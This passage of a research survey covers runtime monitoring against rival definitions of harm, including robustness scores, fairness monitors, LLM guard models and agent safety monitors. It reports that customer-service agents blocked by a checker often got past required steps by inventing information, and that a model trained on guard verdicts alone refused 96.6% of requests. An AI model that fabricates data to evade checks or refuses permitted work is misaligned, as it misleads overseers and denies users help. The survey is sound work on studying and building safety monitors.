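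- A basic condition such as w > 3 scores w − 3.
- "Not φ" scores the same as φ with the sign reversed.
- "φ and ψ" scores the smaller of the two scores, and "φ or ψ" the larger.
- "Always φ" scores the smallest value that φ has at any moment, and "eventually φ" the largest.

Suppose a rule requires that whenever a patient's well-being w drops below 3, it return to at least 5 within two days. "If a then b" means "not a, or b", so each day's score is the larger of w − 3 and the highest value of w − 5 over that day and the next two. A patient with levels of 6, 2, 4, 6 and 6 on five days gets daily scores of 3, 1, 1, 3 and 3. The whole run's score is the smallest of these, 1, which means his level could have been up to one point lower every day without breaking the rule.

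Some harm definitions compare a person's well-being with an earlier level instead of a fixed one. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness for a richer logic that can express such comparisons, for example that a signal must return to the value it had before a disturbance.

A run satisfies the specification if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. A score of 0 is inconclusive, because it doesn't show whether the limit itself is allowed. In the treatment example, a patient who waits ends exactly at his untreated outcome, so his counterfactual margin is always 0. The definition still counts him as unharmed. A monitor should therefore report the verdict as well as the score.

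### Scores for unfinished runs

Until a run ends, its final score is usually unknown. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, compute a lower and an upper bound on it, the lowest and highest scores that any continuation could produce. For future moments, the monitor uses the whole range of possible margins and applies the usual minimums and maximums to both ends of the range. If the upper bound is negative, the run is certain to violate the specification. If the lower bound is positive, the run is certain to satisfy it. If 0 lies between the bounds, the verdict is "?".

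For example, a hospital might rate a patient's condition from 0 to 10 each day for ten days to check that it never drops below 5. After ratings of 6, 7 and 5.5 on the first three days, the final score must lie between −5 and 0.5. If the rating drops to 4 on the fourth day, the upper bound becomes −1, and the verdict cannot change even if the patient recovers.

A simulation can stop as soon as the verdict is certain. In most of the experiments by Deshmukh and colleagues, stopping early saved 10% to 20% of simulation time, and monitoring added less than 1% to it. The simulations typically took several hours.

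Dokhanchi and colleagues instead let the monitor add a predicted future to the observed run. This gives a single number, which may be more convenient for a supervisor, but the number is only as reliable as the prediction.

Bounds can also represent uncertainty about what would have happened otherwise. For a patient of unknown type who is at 6 after surgery, the counterfactual margin is either +4 or −2, the temporal margin is +1, and the non-comparative margin is +3. The minimum of all three therefore lies between −2 and +1.

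### Two patients on the drug

The next example compares two patients after the drug has taken effect. Type A patients end at 4 and type B patients at 6. Every patient starts at 5, but the monitor leaves that level out of the score because it would count type B patients as already three points short of their untreated outcome of 8.

| Patient | Temporal margin | Non-comparative margin | Counterfactual margin | Minimum | Average |
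|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | −1 | +1 | +2 | −1 | 0.67 |
| Type B | +1 | +3 | −2 | −2 | 0.67 |

The minimum margin corresponds to the "any" rule, since it is negative whenever at least one margin is. Likewise, the maximum corresponds to "all" and the middle margin to "most". The type B patient is worse off by the minimum. The average is positive and equal for both patients, so a monitor that used it would miss both violations.

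If the counterfactual definition uses a well-being scale of 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, the same outcomes get different scores.

| Patient | Temporal margin | Non-comparative margin | Counterfactual margin | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | −1 | +1 | +0.2 | −1 | 0.07 |
| Type B | +1 | +3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.27 |

Type A is now worse by the minimum, although nothing has happened to either patient and the three verdicts on each are unchanged. Chalupa and colleagues point out that a score combining different physical units has no direct physical meaning, and they suggest dividing each quantity by its known range. Even when definitions of harm share a unit, a point of harm may not be equally bad under each definition, which is the problem of intertheoretic comparison.

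### The scale problem in automated testing

Engineers have met the same difficulty, which researchers call the scale problem, in falsification, the automated search for runs that violate a specification. A falsifier simulates the system and repeatedly changes the inputs to lower the robustness score until it drops below 0. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, give the example of a car whose speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. At each moment, the score is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. The first number can be in the thousands and the second is in the tens, so the engine speed often determines the score alone, which gives the search no information about the car's speed. Counting revolutions per hour would make this worse.

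Their solution never combines the two scores. It borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each condition is a machine, and playing it means trying to violate that condition:

1. Choose a condition, favouring those on which the search has made the most progress but sometimes trying the others.
2. Change the inputs to lower that condition's score, using only what earlier attempts on the same condition revealed.
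3. Measure progress as the fraction by which the score has fallen since the first attempt, and return to step 1.

If a condition's score falls from 50 to 20, the progress is 0.6. In units a hundred times smaller, the score falls from 5,000 to 2,000, and the progress is still 0.6. To violate a specification that joins two conditions with "or", a run must fail both at the same moment. The search therefore scores one condition only at moments when the other has already failed.

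The researchers compared two versions of this method with Breach, an established falsification tool, on models of an automatic transmission, a fuel controller and a magnetic levitation system with a neural controller. They varied the limits in 11 requirements to get 60 specifications and made 30 attempts at each. The better version found violations more often and faster, on average, for all 11 requirements.

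They also multiplied one of the model's outputs by various factors and adjusted the limits to match, so only the units changed. The table gives the average number of successes in 30 attempts for two of the transmission requirements.

| Requirement | Method | Speed × 0.01 | Speed × 1 | Speed × 10 | Speed × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum speed in third gear | Breach | 30.0 | 20.2 | 15.4 | 19.8 |
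| Minimum speed in third gear | Bandit | 29.4 | 29.2 | 28.2 | 29.4 |
| Limits on both speed and rpm | Breach | 29.6 | 11.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Limits on both speed and rpm | Bandit | 29.4 | 28.0 | 27.6 | 28.0 |

In the last requirement, no input the search tried pushed the engine past its limit, so the only way to violate the specification was through the car's speed. When the speed figures were tiny, they determined the minimum, and Breach succeeded almost every time. Multiplying speed by ten made the two quantities similar in size, as an engineer would do to normalise them, but Breach then failed almost completely because it kept working on the engine limit. Putting quantities on similar scales doesn't guarantee that a combined score directs a search to the right condition.

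A tester can apply this lesson by searching for violations of each definition separately. The published method handles only two conditions, but under the "any" rule a third definition could be treated as a third slot machine. The method can't be used to tell which of two harmful runs is worse, because it never compares scores across conditions.

### Which combined scores have a reliable sign?

Anyone who still wants a single number has several alternatives to the plain minimum. The table applies them to the two patients on the drug, with margins in points of well-being unless stated otherwise.

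| Combination | Type A | Type B | Is the sign reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −1 | −2 | Yes, except at 0 |
| Minimum, with a weight of 0.1 on the counterfactual margin | −1 | −0.2 | Yes, except at 0 |
| Smoothed minimum | −1.17 | −2.05 | Only when positive |
| Plain average | 0.67 | 0.67 | No |
| Average of the violations, counting other margins as 0 | −0.33 | −0.67 | Yes, when negative |
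| Minimum, with each margin divided by the worst possible shortfall | −0.20 | −0.25 | Yes, except at 0 |

Multiplying the margins by positive weights before taking the minimum can't change the minimum's sign, but it can change which run looks worse. The second row has the same effect as changing the counterfactual units.

No choice of weights lets the weighted average reveal the harm to both patients. The average is negative for type A only if the temporal weight is greater than the non-comparative weight plus twice the counterfactual weight. It is negative for type B only if twice the counterfactual weight is greater than the temporal weight plus three times the non-comparative weight. These two conditions can't both hold.

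The smoothed minimum in the table is −(1/k) ln Σ e^(−k·mᵢ), where the mᵢ are the margins and k is 1. It depends on every margin, which helps programs that improve a score step by step. It is always below the true minimum, by up to about 1.1 for three definitions. A positive score therefore means that the run satisfies all of them, but a negative score may be a false alarm. For example, a run with a margin of 0.5 on each definition would score about −0.6. Increasing k reduces the error but makes the score behave more like the plain minimum.

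An average is safe to use if satisfied definitions can't offset violated ones, as in the fifth row. That average is 0 when nothing is violated, so a monitor would need another formula to measure how safe the run was. *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023) describes a monitor for a score based on arithmetic and geometric means, and gives bounds that always contain the final value.

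Another solution is to calculate the verdict separately, so that the score can't affect it. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) does this and compares two ways of scoring "and", one that takes the minimum and one that is additive. The additive score is more sensitive, which helps a search, but it breaks some ordinary laws of logic. For example, joining a violated condition to itself with "and" doubles the size of its score. An advocate of a definition could therefore make a violating run look twice as bad by listing the definition twice, though the verdict would stay the same.

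Normalising removes the effect of units but makes the result depend on the range. On a scale from 0 to 10, the worst temporal shortfall is 5 and the worst counterfactual shortfall for a type B patient is 8, which gives the figures in the last row. If the hospital instead used the worst shortfalls in its records of patients on the drug, which are 1 and 2, both patients would score −1. Some normalised scores also lose information about violations. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) uses a scale from 0 to 1, on which a score of 0 doesn't necessarily mean the run violates the specification. The error values for rulebooks avoid units by ignoring how large a violation is.

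### Violations that the minimum hides

Even when its sign is reliable, the minimum gives only the worst margin. A failed operation on a type A patient leaves him at 0, with margins of −5, −3 and −2 in the order of the earlier tables. The score of −5 doesn't show that he suffered harm under all three definitions.

A monitor's score can also hide what happens after a violation. In *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2023) call this loss of information masking. In their example, a car must stay below a speed of 10 for 100 time units. It breaks the limit at time 20 and reaches 15 at time 30, so the upper bound on its score falls to −5 and can never rise again. The bound doesn't show that the car returns below the limit at time 35, or that it speeds again between times 40 and 45. Similarly, if a patient's well-being goes from 5 to 2, up to 6 and down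 to 4, a standard monitor of the temporal definition would report the first drop and miss the second.

An earlier remedy was to reset the monitor after a violation, which reveals new violations but not whether the current one is getting better or worse. The 2023 paper proposes two causation monitors. The first reports at each moment whether the current value contributes to a violation, contributes to satisfying the specification, or is irrelevant. The second measures how far that value is from contributing. If a car travelling faster than 10 must brake within 5 time units and fails to, the first monitor reports a continuing violation until the car starts braking, then reports the current value as irrelevant.

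This change loses no information, because the lowest distance so far equals the standard upper bound. On four specifications for a fuel controller and a transmission, the second causation monitor took 15 to 81 milliseconds per run, compared with 15 to 42 for the standard monitor. Simulation and monitoring together took about a second.

Causation monitors prevent masking over time but only partly prevent it across definitions. When specifications are joined by "and", the overall distance is still the smallest of their individual distances, so at any moment it reflects only the definition closest to violation or most badly violated. However, the monitor also records which conditions caused the violation and when, including every violated condition. A hospital could use this record to list the definitions behind each episode of harm.

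### What current tools report

RTAMT, a Python library that works with common robotics and simulation software, returns one score for each formula at each update. A user who joins three harm definitions with "and" gets only the lowest of their scores, and has to monitor three separate formulas to see all three. The tool handles requirements about the future by waiting (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, *RTAMT*, 2025). If the system has five seconds to respond to a request, the score arrives five seconds later. Waiting avoids the need to interpret bounds, but some warnings come too late to act on.

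RTAMT can also separate a system's inputs from its outputs, which affects what a margin measures. In one example, a request signal of at least 3 must lead to a grant signal of at least 3, but the request reaches 4 and the grant only 1. The ordinary score is −1, because lowering the request by 1 would have made the rule irrelevant. With the request held fixed, the score is −2, because the grant fell short by 2. For a rule that patients in severe pain must get relief, the second score better measures the hospital's failure, since the first could look mild just because the pain was barely severe enough for the rule to apply.

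SPECOLA, a tool for simulated robots, reports a score and a truth value for each specification at every step. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) used it in *SPECOLA* to show that a single success rate can hide differences between failures. In a bowl-stacking task, a benchmark gave all six failures of the robot-control model π₀.₅ the same score of 15 out of 100. Separate scores for each requirement showed that in one run the bowls were correctly stacked but the arms had not returned to their starting position. In another, the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over. The other four failed in both ways.

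A second case involves competing definitions of excessive force. Two models each made 50 attempts to turn on a stove and put a pot on it, and they succeeded 49 and 50 times. In 42 and 47 of these successful runs, the contact force exceeded 140 newtons, a limit based on an international standard for robots working near people. Most of these forces were brief peaks as a finger pressed the stove button. The researchers therefore wrote another specification, which allows a force above 140 newtons for up to half a second as long as it stays below 280. Of the successful runs, 15 and 12 violated this one. The counts differ because the specifications differ, not because of measurement error, so anyone using them has to decide whether a brief, hard press is dangerous.

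Monitoring lengthened the robots' control loop by an average of 17.6%. Most of this came from reading the simulator's state, which took 3.3 milliseconds per step, while evaluating the specifications took 0.5 milliseconds. Adding another definition that uses the same signals should therefore add little time. A counterfactual definition also needs to know what would have happened under the default action. A simulator that can replay a run exactly could find this out by running the default action from the same starting point. A physical robot can't do this, and SPECOLA does not yet monitor physical robots.

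### One number or several?

The reasons for using a single number are practical. A search program needs a value to minimise, a safety switch needs a trigger, and an engineer with 10,000 runs has to decide which to inspect first. A nurse responding to an alarm has no time to interpret a dozen margins.

However, these uses don't all need the same number, and some don't need a combined score. A safety switch can act on the verdicts, for example by intervening as soon as there is a violation under any definition, so changing the units can't affect its decision. The bandit results show that even a search can work better when it keeps the scores separate. An engineer can review the worst few runs under each definition, comparing only margins that measure the same thing.

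A list also shows which verdicts are already clear. For the patient at 6 after surgery, the combined verdict under the "any" rule is "?", although the verdicts under two of the three definitions are clear. Someone who holds the temporal account would see only the "?", even though the verdict under that account is one of the clear ones.

A monitor should therefore output a verdict and a margin for each rival definition of harm, with the margin in stated units and with lower and upper bounds where it is uncertain. Anyone who needs a single number can calculate it from this list and publish the formula. The list can't be recovered from a single number, because the drug's average of 0.67 could have come from either patient.

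## What has been found when monitors in practice face rival definitions?

Rival definitions already cause problems in programs that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, in classifiers that screen the text going into and out of language models, and in language-model agents that act through software tools. The studies below do not compare the counterfactual, temporal and non-comparative accounts of harm, so their results apply to those accounts only by analogy.

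### Fairness definitions that cannot all hold

Algorithmic fairness is the closest parallel because its rival definitions are already formulas. Suppose a court uses a program that flags some defendants as likely to reoffend. Four common definitions compare how the program treats two groups:

- Demographic parity requires it to flag the same share of each group.
- Equal opportunity requires it to catch the same share of those who go on to reoffend, so the miss rates must be equal.
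- Equalized odds requires equal miss rates and also equal false positive rates, meaning that it wrongly flags the same share of those who do not reoffend.
- Predictive parity requires equal precision, which is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.

In practice, each definition allows differences up to some tolerance. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that COMPAS violated equalized odds because its true and false positive rates differed widely between Black and White Americans.

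An identity due to the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explains why a program may be unable to satisfy all these definitions. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, called its base rate, m the miss rate and v the precision. The program correctly flags a fraction p(1 − m) of the group. Since correct flags make up a share v of all flags, it wrongly flags a fraction p(1 − m)(1 − v)/v. People who do not reoffend make up 1 − p of the group, so

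false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows 1,000 people from each of two groups, with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
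| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Equal opportunity and predictive parity hold here. Equalized odds fails because the groups' false positive rates differ by 15 percentage points, and demographic parity fails because the program flags 50% of one group and 20% of the other. Raising the second group's false positive rate to 20% to match the first's would mean wrongly flagging 160 people instead of 40, and precision in that group would drop to 0.5. When base rates differ, precision, miss rate and false positive rate can all match across groups only if the program never flags anyone wrongly or never catches anyone. Even a perfect program would violate demographic parity, since it would flag exactly the people who reoffend, and the groups reoffend at different rates.

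This does not show that definitions of harm must conflict in the same way. In the treatment example, they conflict because of the actions available to the doctor. A new treatment that brought type A patients to 6 and type B patients to 8 would satisfy all three definitions. A more accurate program reduces the conflict between fairness definitions but cannot end it while the program still makes false alarms. Fairness definitions also concern rates across groups, so no single decision violates them, whereas a harm definition applies to each run.

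### Estimating fairness as decisions arrive

A fairness monitor has to estimate these rates from observed decisions. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, treat the decision-maker as a Markov chain, which is an MDP with no actions to choose, and assume that its probabilities are unknown. After each observation, their monitor outputs an interval for the fairness measure and a level of confidence that the true value lies inside it. The interval narrows with more observations. In tests on bank loans and college admissions, each update took less than a millisecond.

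Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for independent observations, shows roughly how much data this takes. Suppose the observed false positive rates are 20% and 5%, and the tolerance is 0.1. With 100 people who did not reoffend in each group, the 95% interval for the gap runs from below 0 to about 0.45, so the verdict is "?". With 10,000 in each group, it runs from 0.12 to 0.18, and the monitor can report a violation. Adding definitions weakens the overall guarantee. If a monitor reports three definitions with 95% confidence each, the union bound guarantees only 85% confidence that all three intervals are correct.

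The confidence level can also be either the probability that the interval is right at any given moment (a pointwise guarantee) or the probability that it is right at every moment (a uniform guarantee). A uniform guarantee requires wider intervals. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that a monitor with only a pointwise guarantee will almost surely be wrong at some time on an endless run. A regulator who watches continuously and acts on the first alarm therefore needs a uniform guarantee.

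No monitor can estimate long-run fairness without assumptions about how the system may change. Cano and colleagues give the example of a coin that always lands tails until some unknown moment and always heads afterwards. Before the switch, it looks the same as a coin that will land tails forever.

Rival definitions also need different data. Demographic parity needs only the decisions, so a monitor can update it immediately. For COMPAS, checking equalized odds requires data on who reoffended within two years of screening, so a monitor must wait two years to evaluate today's decisions. In lending, equal opportunity concerns people who would repay, but no one can observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the result depends partly on something that did not happen, as it does with counterfactual harm.

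A definition can also conflict with a longer-term version of the same concern. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that lends to eligible people in two groups at equal rates. If the poorer group has a higher risk of default, this policy can lead to more defaults in that group and lower its average credit score further. The bank then satisfies equal opportunity while the gap between the groups' average scores widens. The paper's monitor tracks that gap by calculating how much each repayment or default changes a group's average.

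### What FairMon adds

FairMon makes such monitors easier to write and read. It extends RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data, with operators for conditional probabilities, so a fairness definition in the program looks much like its formula. For COMPAS, this cut the specification of the true positive requirement from 30 lines to 13. FairMon plots the rates as data arrive and marks violations with red bars. Its operators compute observed frequencies, and when data are scarce, users can adjust these frequencies towards a prior estimate.

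Baumeister and colleagues also connected FairMon to the European Union's database of content-moderation decisions. Throughout December 2025, the Google Play Store handled over 90% of its moderation decisions on Italian and English content automatically. For German, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. The languages were treated differently, but people could reasonably disagree about whether German speakers were worse off, because that depends on whether human review is a benefit or a delay.

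### The cost of enforcing one definition

Unlike a monitor, a fairness shield overrules some decisions. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) introduced shields that strictly enforce a group fairness limit over a fixed number of decisions, or at regular intervals, while interfering as little as possible.

*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) measures a shield's interference by the share of decisions it flips. In its example, a website shows adverts from two companies that bid equally, so each should get between 40% and 60% of the space. A simple shield does nothing until a company's average share is about to leave this range, then always flips the decision. An energy shield flips decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the average moves away from 50%. According to the paper, earlier fairness shields gave no long-term guarantee, whereas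 energy shields can keep the average within a tolerated range with high probability and make it converge to a target.

Each flip changes the count by one, so reducing one company's share from 70% to 60% requires flipping at least 10% of decisions. A gentle shield may flip too few decisions. If it flips with probability 4(x − 0.5)², where x is the company's share so far, the share settles at about 64%, with about 6% of decisions flipped. That is still outside the range, so the website would need a steeper function that flips more decisions.

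Enforcing one fairness definition can also break another. Suppose the court adds a shield for demographic parity that brings both groups to 35% flagged. The shield has to clear 150 people in the first group and flag 150 more in the second, changing 15% of all decisions. If it chooses them at random, the miss rate rises from 20% to 44% in the first group and falls to about 16% in the second. Equal opportunity held exactly before the shield and now fails by 28 percentage points, but anyone who monitored only demographic parity would see only an improvement.

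### Guard models with different policies

Guard models are classifiers that label text for language models as harmful or harmless. Developers define harm differently, through written policies and labelled examples. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) compared its own guard with several others on public benchmarks. Its guard has a middle label, "controversial", which a user can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table shows results for harmful prompts on two benchmarks. The F1 score combines precision with the share of harmful texts caught, and 100 means perfect agreement with the benchmark's labels.

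| Guard model | Aegis | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 70.3 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 76.0 | 81.3 |

WildGuard does better on Aegis and ShieldGemma does better on OpenAI Moderation, so neither benchmark is harder for both guards. The last two rows are stronger evidence of a difference in policy, because they come from the same classifier and differ only in how they count its middle label. Aegis uses a strict definition of harm and OpenAI Moderation uses a permissive one. A guard can therefore score badly because its definition differs from the benchmark's, even if it makes few mistakes by its own definition.

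The choice of mode also affects Qwen3Guard-8B's average score on seven English prompt benchmarks. The reported average of 90.0 uses whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. With one mode throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a rival guard with only two labels. The higher figure is useful only to a company that knows its own policy and can choose the matching mode.

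The policies differed less for responses than for prompts. The Qwen Team suggests that some benchmarks allow borderline prompts, on the assumption that the model will answer safely, while others block them. Developers may therefore agree on which answers are harmful but still label the same prompt differently.

Some monitors differ in the subjects they cover, and no threshold can remove that difference. Qwen3Guard's policy includes a category for false information about governments, historical events and public figures. On the team's own Chinese test set of politically sensitive prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 88.6 in strict mode, while WildGuard scored 17.8 and Llama Guard 3 scored 19.8. Since the team wrote both the policy and the test, the gap mainly reflects differences in what the guards are meant to detect.

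Two judges can also disagree about the same model's behaviour. The team trained a small language model with rewards for safety and helpfulness and penalties for refusing. A larger Qwen model then judged 86.5% of its responses safe, while WildGuard judged 98.1% safe. Before training, the figures were 47.5% and 64.7%. When the reward came from the guard's safety verdict alone, both judges rated nearly every response safe, but the model refused 96.6% of requests. These figures are for the model when it answered without a separate reasoning step.

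### Where the middle label comes from

A label for disputed cases sounds like a way to represent rival definitions, but the Qwen team did not obtain it by asking people with different views. It split its training data into two halves and used each half to label the other:

1. Train two classifiers on the first half, with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one is stricter than the other.
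2. Apply both to the second half, and label a text "controversial" if they disagree.
3. Swap the halves and repeat.

A larger model then helped to correct errors in the labels.

This method finds texts near the boundary of a single policy and can miss texts on which people are firmly divided. If the training data consistently label some political joke as safe, both classifiers will probably call it safe, even if half the population finds it harmful. A text may also fall near the boundary just because it is badly written, and so be labelled "controversial" when no rival definitions of harm are involved. The label is still useful in practice, since loose mode raised the scores on the permissive benchmarks by more than ten points.

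### Categories that describe different things

Guards can also differ in what their categories describe. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, examined 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies, benchmarks and policies. They found that 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's own situation or the effect on the user. The other 30, including all 13 of WildGuard's, were too vague to classify.

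People using different taxonomies of harm could agree on every fact of a case and still give different verdicts. If someone asks for help breaking into a neighbour's email account and the model refuses, the exchange may be a violation under a taxonomy based on intent, such as Anthropic's usage policy, but not under one based on outputs, such as Llama Guard's. If a teenager becomes so dependent on a chatbot that she stops seeing her friends, although every reply is polite, only categories about the user's situation cover the case, such as those for emotional dependency in SproutBench, a child-safety benchmark.

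The counts depend on which taxonomies the audit included, and eight of the 17 are child-focused or research frameworks. Without them, the emphasis on outputs would be even clearer, because 14 of the 15 categories about users come from child-safety benchmarks. The other is OpenAI's self-harm category. The audit compares written definitions and does not run the classifiers on the same texts, so it can't show how often their results differ.

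### Predicting an agent's violations

A guard model judges a piece of text, but an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, give the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves to fetch a parcel. Their monitor tries to predict the violation before it happens:

1. An expert defines what counts as unsafe, here leaving the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. The relevant yes-or-no facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time is up. Each possible combination of answers is an abstract state.
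2. The program records past runs and counts how often one abstract state follows another, which gives a Markov chain. It adds one to the count of every transition that is possible in principle, so that a rare event does not get a probability of zero.
3. While the robot works, the monitor computes the probability of staying safe from the current state. If this falls below a threshold, it either stops the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt.

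The researchers tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Intervention and threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings to the agent cut unsafe runs by about 65% and kept about 80% of the original completions. Stopping at 0.5 did worse on both measures, so it is not on the Pareto curve. Stopping at 0.9 was the safest, but at least 87% of tasks then ended safely but incomplete.

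The monitor also gave early warnings in a driving simulator, where the car used neural networks and hand-written rules instead of a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, it warned of every violation in seven scenarios, between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and raised no false alarms on safe runs. With a threshold of 0.7, its earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but it flagged every safe run.

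Probabilities avoid the scale problem that affects robustness scores because a probability of 0.9 means the same thing for any specification, though it doesn't show how bad a violation would be. REDriver, an earlier tool that uses robustness, gave no advance warning in three of the scenarios at its lowest threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard warned more than 13 seconds ahead in two of them, but only 0.01 seconds ahead in the third.

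The probabilities are only as accurate as the learned chain. Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per task or scenario, although by their own analysis a formal guarantee for the property they check needs at least 185. The chain also assumes that the future depends only on the current abstract state. If the robot behaves differently after several interruptions and the abstract state does not record them, the prediction may be wrong.

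### Blocking unsafe actions

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, asked whether an agent can still finish its work safely once a checker blocks its unsafe actions. Two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, acted as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop in 2,970 simulated conversations. They had to verify customers' identities, get explicit consent before irreversible transactions and use only genuine data. A conversation counted as unsafe if the agent violated at least one of these requirements, which is the "any" rule applied to requirements that complement one another.

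The checker intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. After a block, they succeeded in at most 21% of cases. They often got past a required step by supplying invented information. Checking also at least doubled the text the models had to process.

Several features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from it. The checker and the agent were the same language model, and after three attempts in one turn, the agent's last proposal went through even if the checker had rejected it. The paper describes the 94% as a share of actions in one place and as a share of episodes in another. Both models tested are also small and far less capable than some others, so some of the failures may reflect limited ability.

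Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) include this result in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies. They grade the evidence, which comes from one study in a narrow domain, as "Very Low", the lowest level of certainty in the GRADE system. This means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They give seven of their nine main claims this grade, even though they start each claim at "High" and GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at "Low".

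The survey also describes Agent-C, which avoided the trade-off. It steers the model towards a permitted action as the model writes, instead of rejecting a finished proposal. In tests on retail and airline tasks, it raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%. How a monitor intervenes may therefore matter as much as how many violations it catches.

### Translating the definitions

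All of this assumes that the formal specification means what its author intended. The survey reports results from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best model with special training reached 34.2%. Dantas and colleagues grade this evidence "Very Low" too. The figures are out of date as a measure of language models' abilities, and a planning problem is not a definition of harm, but they show that a well-formed formula can easily have the wrong meaning.

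Each added definition is another chance for a translation error. If each of three harm definitions is translated correctly with probability 0.342 and errors are independent, all three are correct with probability 0.04. Even at 0.95 each, the probability is only 0.86. A mistranslation could also create a conflict between definitions that agree, or hide a real conflict, and the monitor's output would not reveal the error.

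### Does any of these systems track several accounts of harm?

None of these systems is shown monitoring several definitions of harm at once. FairMon comes close, since a user can write a separate alarm for each fairness definition, but its COMPAS demonstration plots only true positive rates. Qwen3Guard offers two thresholds on one policy. The customer-service checker applies one set of rules, and ProbGuard handles one property at a time.

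An engineer could run a separate copy of ProbGuard for each definition. Computing time would not be a serious obstacle, because a lookup took under 50 milliseconds in the household tests even with 32 abstract states. Choosing the abstract states is harder, because facts selected for one definition may be useless for another. If a hospital records only whether a patient is below 3, the monitor can apply the non-comparative definition, but it treats patients at 4 and 6 as being in the same state. The temporal definition requires distinguishing between them, and the counterfactual definition also requires the patient's untreated outcome.

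## What does a fixed list of definitions leave out?

Every method described so far starts from a finite list of definitions of harm written in advance, and its results cover only those definitions. Two ideas from mid-twentieth-century philosophy give reasons to doubt that any such list can be complete.

### Can a definition settle every future case?

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most empirical concepts have open texture, meaning that however carefully people define a word, a case could arise that the definition doesn't settle. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his example of a cat that grows gigantic or comes back to life after dying. Nothing in the past use of "cat" determines whether this is an extraordinary cat or a new species.

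Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can make it precise by agreeing on a height. They can't remove open texture this way because they don't know in advance where the gaps will appear. In an example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy, "mother" seemed clear until one woman could provide the egg, another carry the child and a third bring it up.

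Suppose a fertility clinic had verified the formula "treatments never endanger the mother". If one woman provides the egg and another carries the child, the formula doesn't determine whose health it concerns. Shapiro and Roberts describe three ways to deal with a new case: people can decide it one way or the other, let the word have several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". A clinic that coined new terms would need a variable and a specification for each of the two women.

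Harm has an open texture too, even when formalised. G (w ≥ 3) is either true or false on every run of the model, but someone has to decide what value of w describes a real patient. Suppose a drug makes a patient content with a condition he had always dreaded. People who know all the facts could disagree about whether his well-being has risen or fallen. None of the three harm definitions can settle this disagreement, because they all take w as given.

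One objection to Waismann is that science settles many of his cases. He imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers would answer that "gold" refers to whatever has a certain atomic structure, so physicists could find out whether the substance is gold. Shapiro and Roberts reply that people also classify things for purposes other than science. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. The objection is weaker still for harm, since no experiment could show whether the contented patient has suffered a loss.

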